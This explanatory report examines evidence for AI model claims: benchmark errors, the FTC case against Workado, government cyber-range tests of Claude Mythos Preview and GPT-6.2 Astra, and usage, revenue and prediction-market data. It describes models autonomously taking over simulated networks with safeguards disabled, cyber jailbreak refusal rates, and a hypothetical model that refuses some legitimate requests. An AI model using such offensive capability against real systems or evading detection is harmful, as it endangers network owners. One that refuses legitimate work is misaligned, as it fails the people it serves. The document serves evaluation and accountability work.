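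Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive AI published a postmortem nearly a month after Reflection 70B's launch. He had found a bug in the original benchmarking code that made several scores too high, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. Some other scores were higher in the new tests than at launch, and Chaudhary could not reproduce all of the original results. The mix of higher and lower scores fits carelessness better than a plan to inflate everything, but the bug does not fully explain the launch claims.

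Chaudhary also released material that let others test the model and repeat the training. If the team had published this material on September 5, someone would probably have found the bug within days.

### Organizations that re-test every new model

Most of the people who tested Reflection 70B were volunteers who interrupted other work to do it. Epoch AI, ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, test new models routinely. They fix the questions, the harness and the scoring rule in advance, so a developer can't choose conditions that favor its latest model.

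Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists how many questions each test has and how many times the company repeats them, from once for 3,000 factual questions to five times for 40 hard physics problems. A full run takes 6,252 attempts for each model and setting. Five of the nine tests are private.

Repeats matter most on small tests, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the model's chance of solving a task, then a score from n tasks and r runs has a standard error of

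√(W / (n × r))

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks. Suppose a model always solves or always fails two-thirds of them, and has a 70% chance of solving each of the others. W is then 0.07, and the standard error of a single run is about 3.2 points. Two honest testers who each run the test once could easily differ by up to 9 points, or about 5 if each runs it three times, as Artificial Analysis does. Chance variation between runs could therefore explain the 3.5-point gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for GPT-6 Astra on this test.

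ARC Prize runs each test only once, which is a weakness in its table for GPT-6 Astra because some of the results are odd. In the standard harness, for example, the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little. A second run would show whether a little reasoning really lowers the score or the first run was unlucky.

Testers presumably run a test only once because of the cost. At list prices, the 12 runs in that table cost about $359,000 in total. ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 a run, but all 12 cost more than that, and the most expensive cost $49,791. A small nonprofit can't spend that much on every model, and a tester that accepts free access from developers becomes more dependent on them.

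ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from the AI companies whose models it tests. It discloses them, denies donors access to its hidden games, and has an academic panel review its methods, though not each result. ARC Prize announced that it used its first donations from AI laboratories partly to build more and better games for ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can check some of its work because the harness is public. *Benchmarking Agent*, from ARC Prize, explains how to run it on the public games, but outsiders can't check scores on the hidden ones.

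Developers also control early access. Anyone can pay to test a released model, but a tester needs the model in advance to publish on launch day, when a score attracts the most attention. ARC Prize had its GPT-6 Astra results ready on launch day. Its policy is to publish results for unreleased models within 30 days of their release, and it does not let sponsors delay them. But a developer can still refuse early access, or change the model after early testing, as OpenAI did with o3.

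ARC Prize avoids this problem in its annual competition by having entrants hand over their whole system, which it runs offline on puzzles they have never seen. The winners publish their solutions. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. This kind of check leaves no doubt about which model, harness or questions produced the score, but companies that sell access to secret models are unlikely to agree to it.

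A standing tester can also change what people conclude from a launch by using different tests from the developer's. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, the same as its predecessor, even though OpenAI had announced large gains on the benchmarks it selected. The gains seem to have been uneven, since TNW reports that the model improved on factual errors and long office tasks but got worse at banking support and scientific programming. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day and has since replaced it again, so a score from September can't be compared with one from December.

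### When a failed check has legal force

Shumer apologized, but OpenAI did not need to. In the United States, a developer can face legal consequences for using an accuracy figure to sell a product without good evidence for that figure.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss if half of the texts came from AI. The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model only to classify academic writing, although the company claimed to have used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

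The independent test showed that the claim was wrong for ordinary customers, but the FTC did not have to rely on that alone. Its complaint under section 5(a) of the FTC Act alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it at the time (Federal Register, 2025). A company can therefore break the law by claiming a number without adequate evidence at the time, even if the number might be right.

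Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order bars the company from making claims about how well such products work unless the claims are not misleading and are backed by "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement, according to the FTC.

The case would not easily apply to o3. Workado made an unqualified claim about a product on sale, while Chen described an internal result for an unreleased model and mentioned the unusual settings. A developer that advertised such a score for the version it was selling would be at greater risk of a similar case. It is still unclear how much evidence the developer would need. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects regulators to want information about how the model was tested and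 trained.

### What a developer needs to disclose

Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so anyone trying to reproduce it would not have known which number to aim for. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points.

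Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked in the system card for details of OpenAI's internal test of factual errors and found that the card did not even give the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes normal but proposed that companies at least say what changed when they revise a figure.

An outsider who wants to reproduce a score needs the following from the developer:

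- **Model:** the exact version and date, and whether customers can use it.
- **Harness:** the code, the system prompt, the tools, and the settings for memory and retained reasoning.
- **Computing:** the effort setting, the limits on length and time, the number of attempts at each question, and how the developer chose among the answers.
- **Questions:** the version of the benchmark, the number of questions, any that the developer left out, and the reason.
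- **Prior access:** who paid for the benchmark, and which questions and answers the developer had seen before the test.
- **Scoring:** the marking code, the rule for partial credit, and the name and instructions of any AI judge.
- **Variation:** the number of full runs, the score from each, and the results at every setting the developer tried.
- **Outputs:** the model's answer to each question, or, if the questions are secret, the name of an outsider who holds the answers and can check them.
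- **Corrections:** a dated record of each change to a published score, with the cause.

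## Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

A developer can prevent outsiders from reproducing a score by withholding the model, even if it publishes every other detail they need. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model dangerously good at hacking. Outsiders had to judge that claim from tests by a government institute, statements by companies Anthropic had chosen, and the experience of programmers who received the model's bug reports.

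Anthropic wrote in its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old.

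Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, and said it needed better safeguards before offering such models widely. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. They received up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

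A test can show whether a model can break into software, but whether the model is too dangerous to release also depends on how well safeguards work, how fast companies repair their software and who would use the model.

### What the restriction removed

Votes, ordinary user reports and open replication all require access to the model, so Anthropic's decision to restrict access ruled out all three. Arena's visitors could not compare Mythos Preview with a rival, and independent testers could not pay to run benchmarks on it. Only people at selected organizations could try it on their own code and report disappointing results. With Llama 4, user reports had exposed a problem with the votes, because people who downloaded the model noticed that it differed from the one on Arena. Anthropic's later Fable models are public, but their safeguards can reroute cybersecurity requests to an older model,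 so they don't fill this gap.

As a partial substitute, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws that nobody had yet fixed. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it doesn't reveal what the document says. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. This rules out inventing a discovery afterwards, but it can't show how much the search cost or how much people helped.

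Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's announcement of the model was marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus quotes one who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell what role people had played. Anthropic had published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Within days of the launch, the podcaster Rob Wiblin posted an explainer video that some people later called alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on that question.

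### The institute's first tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did have access to Mythos Preview. In April it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, a model has to take over a simulated network, called a cyber range, in many steps. The institute estimated that its 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

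Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, did not finish in any of its ten attempts. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, Mythos Preview would still have all three successes about 10% of the time. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. These averages are better evidence of a difference because they include every attempt.

The range had no active defenders, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

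The success rate also depends on how many tokens (fragments of text) the model can use. The institute allowed 100 million per attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read the evaluation as support for Anthropic and relayed another writer's observation that the institute got better results the more it spent.

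In May the institute reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had failed to do. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that there were two versions of Mythos Preview and that the Cooling Tower result came from the stronger one, which Glasswing participants had been using since April 7. The institute's first test therefore probably understated the capabilities of the model those participants were using.

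OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In February, the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

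### Partners and maintainers

After a month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new class of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, though it was also using OpenAI's models.

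The partners know their own software, so they can tell a real flaw from a false alarm better than most outsiders. But Anthropic chose them and gave them free usage, and some sell security products, which people are more likely to buy when they worry about hackers.

Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software and reported 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms examined 1,752 of them and judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Claude had therefore overrated or misidentified more than a third of the sample. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, notes that the project used Claude to score severity. If the partners' total of 10,000 relies on similar scores, it should be reduced by a similar proportion.

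Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Epoch AI reports that the model found one minor vulnerability and gave curl's maintainers four false positives. VulnCheck, apparently describing the same five reports, counts one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. However, people and other AI tools had already searched curl's code heavily, which may have left few flaws for even a much better tool to find.

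Maintainers also have to verify the reported flaws and distribute repairs, which takes time. By early June they had fixed only 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That doesn't mean the other reports were wrong, but the number of reported flaws is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

### How Epoch AI reached two different findings

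In June, Epoch AI compiled the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had advertised together: finding flaws in software and exploiting known flaws by turning them into working attacks.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores against their release dates. Scores had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, which would not have reached the model's score until about November. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

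The index also helps explain why some people had seen no difference between the two models. They had used scores from the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or from benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap.

The evidence for this finding is good, though not all of it is independent. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four sets of tests. Anthropic created and ran one of them. Another is the institute's ranges, whose results came from outside Anthropic.

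For finding flaws, Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 organizations. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. That is a striking rise, but it coincided with a surge in spending on the search, including Anthropic's free usage. The number of flaws found depends on both:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

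A rise of 262% means 3.62 times as many flaws. The organizations could have reached that total by spending 3.62 times as much on an older model, if it kept finding flaws at the same rate, or by spending twice as much on a newer model that found 1.81 times as many flaws per dollar. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. A partner could distinguish them by giving an old and a new model the same code and budget, then having people check the reports without knowing which model wrote each one.

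Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. That shows some skill in older or cheaper models, but recognizing a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large program. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a private Anthropic test in which models look for flaws and try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

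Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but so were earlier models, which left the practical gain unclear. Epoch expected the main benefits to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The security firms' results are compatible with this, since a model can judge severity better than its predecessors and still overrate many flaws.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

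In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model would have "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its risk framework. In November, it said that GPT-6.2 Astra met that threshold. One criterion for the level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

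The AI Security Institute's next report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), appeared on December 1 and supports that rating. The Zero Energy range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The table gives the number of complete takeovers in each of the institute's tests.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 |
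| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, second test | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, second test | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run. The institute has not yet published a Zero Energy result for any other developer's model, so the results don't show that OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic.

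Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions made the attack easier in several ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, which is sensible when measuring ability, but it means the test did not show what a member of the public could do. No security team was watching, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

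The setup error most weakens the support for OpenAI's rating, because an attack that begins partly inside a network is not quite an attack from start to finish. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately. Repeating the run 12 times doesn't remove this problem, since every run used the same network. Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over Zero Energy, but they don't show how many other networks it could take over.

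The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion about the earlier Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened", because Zero Energy follows many good security practices but is smaller than most company networks. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, so the large gains on other tasks may not extend to avoiding detection.

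### Reasons to overstate and understate danger

A developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and may look prudent for holding it back. But the claim can also frighten customers and lead governments to intervene. Anthropic later reported that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

These incentives can lead a company to exaggerate both its model's ability and its safeguards, because it can tell customers that the model is exceptionally powerful and tell governments that it is under control. Each claim therefore needs its own check. Zero Energy tested only ability. For safeguards, OpenAI reports from its own test that Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, which try to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts.

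A claim is more believable when the developer gives something up to act on it. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI was quick to offer government offices a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, while the White House was still negotiating access to Anthropic's model. However, Anthropic may have given up little, because demand was already straining its infrastructure that spring and it might have struggled to serve the model widely anyway.

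Outside testers can show that a developer has understated a model's hacking ability more easily than they can show that it has exaggerated, because one successful attack refutes the claim that a model is harmless, while a failed attack may only reflect a poor test. Mythos Preview failed on the Cooling Tower range in April, but the version Anthropic's partners were using could finish it, so that failure would have been a poor reason to dismiss Anthropic's claim.

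Some industry statements played down the jump. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped found, used the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend", although it described the models' performance on hacking tasks as extraordinary. Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview conflicts with that heading, because the estimate's whole confidence interval is ahead of the trend.

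Figures on real attacks don't yet show whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing repairs at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the restrictions and repairs were working. By late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, so the rise is weak evidence of what they would have done with Mythos Preview.

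Open models may eventually reach this level of ability, which would let anyone test it. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months on hacking tests. The gap later narrowed, but the institute cautioned that open models might not match Mythos Preview's jump in ability as quickly. Even if they did, outsiders would be testing a different model, so they would still need access to the version Anthropic's partners had to check what the company said in April 2026.

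## Sales, usage and prediction markets as evidence of quality

Customers test a model every day at their own expense once its developer puts it on sale, which Anthropic did not do with Mythos Preview. A company that picks the wrong model pays for it and then pays its staff to fix the mistakes, while an Arena voter loses nothing by picking the wrong answer. Customers also try models on their own work, often for months, so their choices should contain information that a quick vote lacks.

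A short calculation shows why a buyer might accept a high price. For each task,

buyer's cost = price + chance of failure × cost of a failure to the buyer

Suppose one model charges $1 a task and fails 10% of the time, while another charges 10 cents and fails 20% of the time. If each failure costs $50 to fix, the expected cost per task is $6.00 for the first model and $10.10 for the second. A well-informed buyer will therefore pay ten times the price for the first model, and an outsider who sees many buyers do so has good reason to think it is more reliable on their work. But sales and usage figures also depend on many things besides reliability.

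### What OpenRouter's token counts record

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. For each request, it logs which model the customer chose and the number of input and output tokens, including reasoning tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses logs covering more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers did not read the conversations, so they could not tell whether any answer was right.

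Some of the figures look like evidence of quality. Customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet Claude processed about one and a half times as many tokens. A low price was not enough to attract customers, since a small Qwen model that cost 5 cents processed roughly one nine-thousandth as many tokens as Claude. Anthropic also received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period. Spending is a better measure than tokens of what customers were willing to pay, but it favours expensive models, because a model priced twice as high brings in twice the money for the same work.

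The study's lead author, who designed it and wrote the paper, works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Most of the other contributors work for OpenRouter. They conclude that no single model dominates and that developers should use several, which is also the main argument for using OpenRouter. The data are probably biased toward that conclusion, because people who want to switch between models are the most likely to sign up for OpenRouter. People who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or run open models on their own computers, don't appear in the logs.

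OpenRouter was also growing fast, roughly tenfold from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion, according to Aubakirova and Midha's (2025) announcement of the study. A model could therefore keep all its customers and still lose share on the platform if new users preferred other models.

### How token share can change when quality does not

A model's share of tokens depends on how many requests it receives and how long they are:

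share of A = (requests to A × tokens per request to A) / total tokens for all models

The table applies this to two imaginary models, A and B, that start out equally good and equally popular. Quality changes only in the last row.

| What happens | A's requests × tokens | B's requests × tokens | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 × 5,000 | 100 × 5,000 | 50% |
| A cuts its price and takes 20 of B's requests | 120 × 5,000 | 80 × 5,000 | 60% |
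| A is free for a week and attracts 100 new requests | 200 × 5,000 | 100 × 5,000 | 67% |
| A writes more without answering any better | 100 × 7,000 | 100 × 5,000 | 58% |
| An app makes A its default, moving 30 requests | 130 × 5,000 | 70 × 5,000 | 65% |
| A improves, so users need fewer attempts | 80 × 5,000 | 100 × 5,000 | 44% |

The last row is plausible. The two memory settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 also cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been. On a chart of token share, that improvement would have looked like a sharp drop in popularity.

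Request length strongly affects token counts on OpenRouter. By late 2025, the average request contained more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so about 94% of the tokens were input. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens. A model that programmers favour will therefore have a large share of tokens even if it handles a modest share of requests.

Free offers also affected the study. xAI gave away one of its models through some consumer apps, and in late November its traffic, which had been mostly programming, broadened to include roleplay and academic work. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of developers' shares of programming because its substantial usage had been free for a time. That was reasonable, but the other companies' shares are therefore shares of a market that excludes one large competitor.

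The effect of price is harder to estimate. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and inferred that demand responds weakly to price. But they compared different models, and more expensive models tend to be better. Their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise put off, so the comparison probably understates how much use rises when one model gets cheaper. Based on the study's figure, the 20% price cut that came with GPT-6.2 Astra should have raised use by only 1% to 1.4%, so an observer who relied on it would attribute almost any larger rise to quality.

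Defaults can matter even more, because many customers never choose. Most Claude Code users kept the effort setting Anthropic had picked. If an app's maker switches its default model to save money, thousands of people may start using the new model without comparing it with others.

### Customers who stay

Continued use should be better evidence than a first trial, which may only reflect curiosity. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they started using a model and measured how many were active in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the model five months later, while later groups left faster. The researchers interpret the early groups that stayed as a sign that a model had solved a problem no earlier model could.

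They also describe the same users as locked in, because they had built their software around the model. The retention figure can't separate these two explanations. By the fifth month, the May users of Claude Sonnet 4 could have moved to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been gaining share rapidly since late September. Some probably stayed because switching meant rewriting and retesting software that already worked.

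User departures are easier to interpret. Every monthly group of Llama 4 Maverick users on OpenRouter shrank quickly, which is consistent with the released version's 32nd place on Arena. However, some users may have moved Maverick to their own servers, where OpenRouter couldn't count them. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had poor retention but was among the most heavily used models on the platform, so its figures could support calling it either a success or a failure.

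Customers who leave a model and later return may be the most informative. For two DeepSeek models, the number of active users in some groups fell early and then rose again. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the returning users had tried the alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them better. If so, they had compared the models on their own work, although they may have come back for the low price.

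### Anthropic's revenue in a bad spring

Anthropic's sales show little sign that anything went wrong with Claude Code in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the figures from the company's November filing for its planned stock market listing. Revenue grew by about 144%, to $11.6 billion, in the second quarter, the same quarter in which Anthropic admitted that three of its own changes had made Claude Code worse.

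The figure doesn't show that customers were satisfied. The quarter had only about 15 days, out of 91, when any of the three changes was in effect, and Claude Code was only one of Anthropic's products. New demand could easily have hidden any lost revenue. If the faults had cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue for the whole quarter, growth without them would have been about 157% instead of 144%. Outsiders didn't know what growth to expect, so they couldn't have recognized the lower figure as a disappointment.

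Contracts delay the reaction further. A company with a one-year contract may be unhappy in April but keep paying until the following spring. A customer who pays by the token pays again for each repeated attempt, so a fault can even raise revenue for a while. When a seller struggles to meet demand, as Anthropic did that spring, frustrated customers who leave free up capacity for others, so sales barely change.

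Growth then slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion. There are simpler explanations for this than a delayed effect of the spring's faults. The same increase in dollars is a smaller percentage of a larger total. The filing also attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue to lower prices on new model versions and to contractual discounts. Without that loss, growth would have been about 52%. Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may have forced the price cuts, in which case quality could have held steady while customers found similar quality for less elsewhere.

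Profit is also hard to interpret, because a company can lose money on an excellent model or make money on a mediocre one. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it was buying computing power through expensive short-term deals.

Anthropic could learn much more from its own records than outsiders can from a securities filing, which combines all customers into one total. It could check whether customers who often returned to idle sessions, where the caching bug occurred, cancelled more often than similar customers who rarely did. That comparison would come close to measuring how many cancellations the bug caused.

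### What a bet on the "best AI model" predicts

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract trades at 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. Combined trading on such markets reached $44 billion in 2025, according to *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026). Several contracts ask which company will have the best AI model on a given date, and people sometimes quote the prices as if they were an independent verdict on the models.

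The contract terms define "best" narrowly. On one Polymarket contract, whose terms appear in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the winner is the company ranked first on Arena's leaderboard. If two models tie even on their exact scores, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* specifies the text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2025, with style control on. Style control can change the winner. It had moved Meta's experimental Llama 4 from second place to fifth.

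A price on such a contract is a forecast of a ranking. Traders may run their own tests to improve the forecast, but they get paid for predicting how Arena's voters will vote, even when they think the voters are wrong. Every weakness of the ranking therefore carries over to the price. The contract also gives people with no connection to any developer a reason to rig votes.

Other contracts depend on benchmark scores. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes one on the exchange Kalshi that pays according to which company leads the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten so that models can't rely on memorized answers. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Traders priced Anthropic's chance of leading on December 31 at nearly 60%, while the median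 forecasts from a panel of eight experts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

Both groups could see the same scores. The panel was considering future launches, and seven of its members named a possible new coding model from OpenAI as the event most likely to change the result. The price thus depended on release schedules as well as on how good the models were in August. It also depended on which companies were listed, because all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. Abacus.AI, which made the fifth-place model, had no contract, and the panel put the chance of an unlisted company winning at 9.5%.

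In October, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the month's best model, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. It presented these prices as the market's judgement of each company's technical strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had led Arena's web development leaderboard a month earlier. If the October contract used the text leaderboard, as the one for December 2025 did, traders could give OpenAI almost no chance of winning and still prefer its model for building a website.

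A high price also doesn't mean a large lead. In early September, Anthropic's lead over other companies on Arena's text leaderboard corresponded to winning only about 51% of battles. A contract on Anthropic that settled on that leaderboard could still have traded at almost $1 in its final hour, because traders would have been nearly certain about the order of two models that most users could hardly tell apart.

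Dubach cites a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, which found that on the day before every meeting since 2022, Kalshi's markets had matched the central bank's interest-rate decision. That is impressive, but central bankers meet on published dates and usually signal what they intend to do, whereas an AI developer can release a model without warning. Contracts on AI models would need a long record of their own before anyone could judge their accuracy. If prices are accurate, about 70% of contracts priced at 70 cents should pay out. A monthly contract that always traded at that price should then pay out about eight times a year, compared with about seven if the true chance were 60%, so it would take many years to tell an accurate market from one that is 10 points too confident.

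### Bets by people who may have known

Some prediction market traders may have inside information. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious but proves little by itself, since an outsider can also guess a launch date from rumours or get lucky.

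A firing at OpenAI is firmer evidence of insider trading. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* cites a WIRED report that the company dismissed an employee who, according to its head of applications, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The same reporting mentions 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on events such as the launches of Sora and GPT-5, but nobody has shown how many belonged to insiders.

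The best-documented prosecution concerns search data rather than AI models. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a Google security engineer in May 2026 and accused him of making more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for on Google. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the allegations novel. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that the engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

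Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses about prediction markets and found that few had explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception. It had banned bets based on confidential information shortly before it fired the employee.

According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets improve the signal. This argument has some force for forecasting a launch date, though the insider profits at other traders' expense. It is much weaker for judging quality. An employee who has seen the results of a private test on Arena could know that a forthcoming model will probably take first place. If that employee bets, the price will become a better forecast of Arena's ranking, but it will provide no evidence about whether Arena's voters picked the right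 model.

### Harm that buyers do not pay for

Market data are weakest as evidence of safety, because buyers consider only their own losses. Suppose a company is choosing between two models to run an automated service. Model C is slightly more useful to the company. Model D refuses some legitimate requests but is much less likely to harm outsiders, for example by leaking their private data or helping someone defraud them. The table gives hypothetical expected costs for each task.

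| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Price and the buyer's own losses | $6 | $7 |
| Harm to other people | $10 | $1 |
| Total | $16 | $8 |

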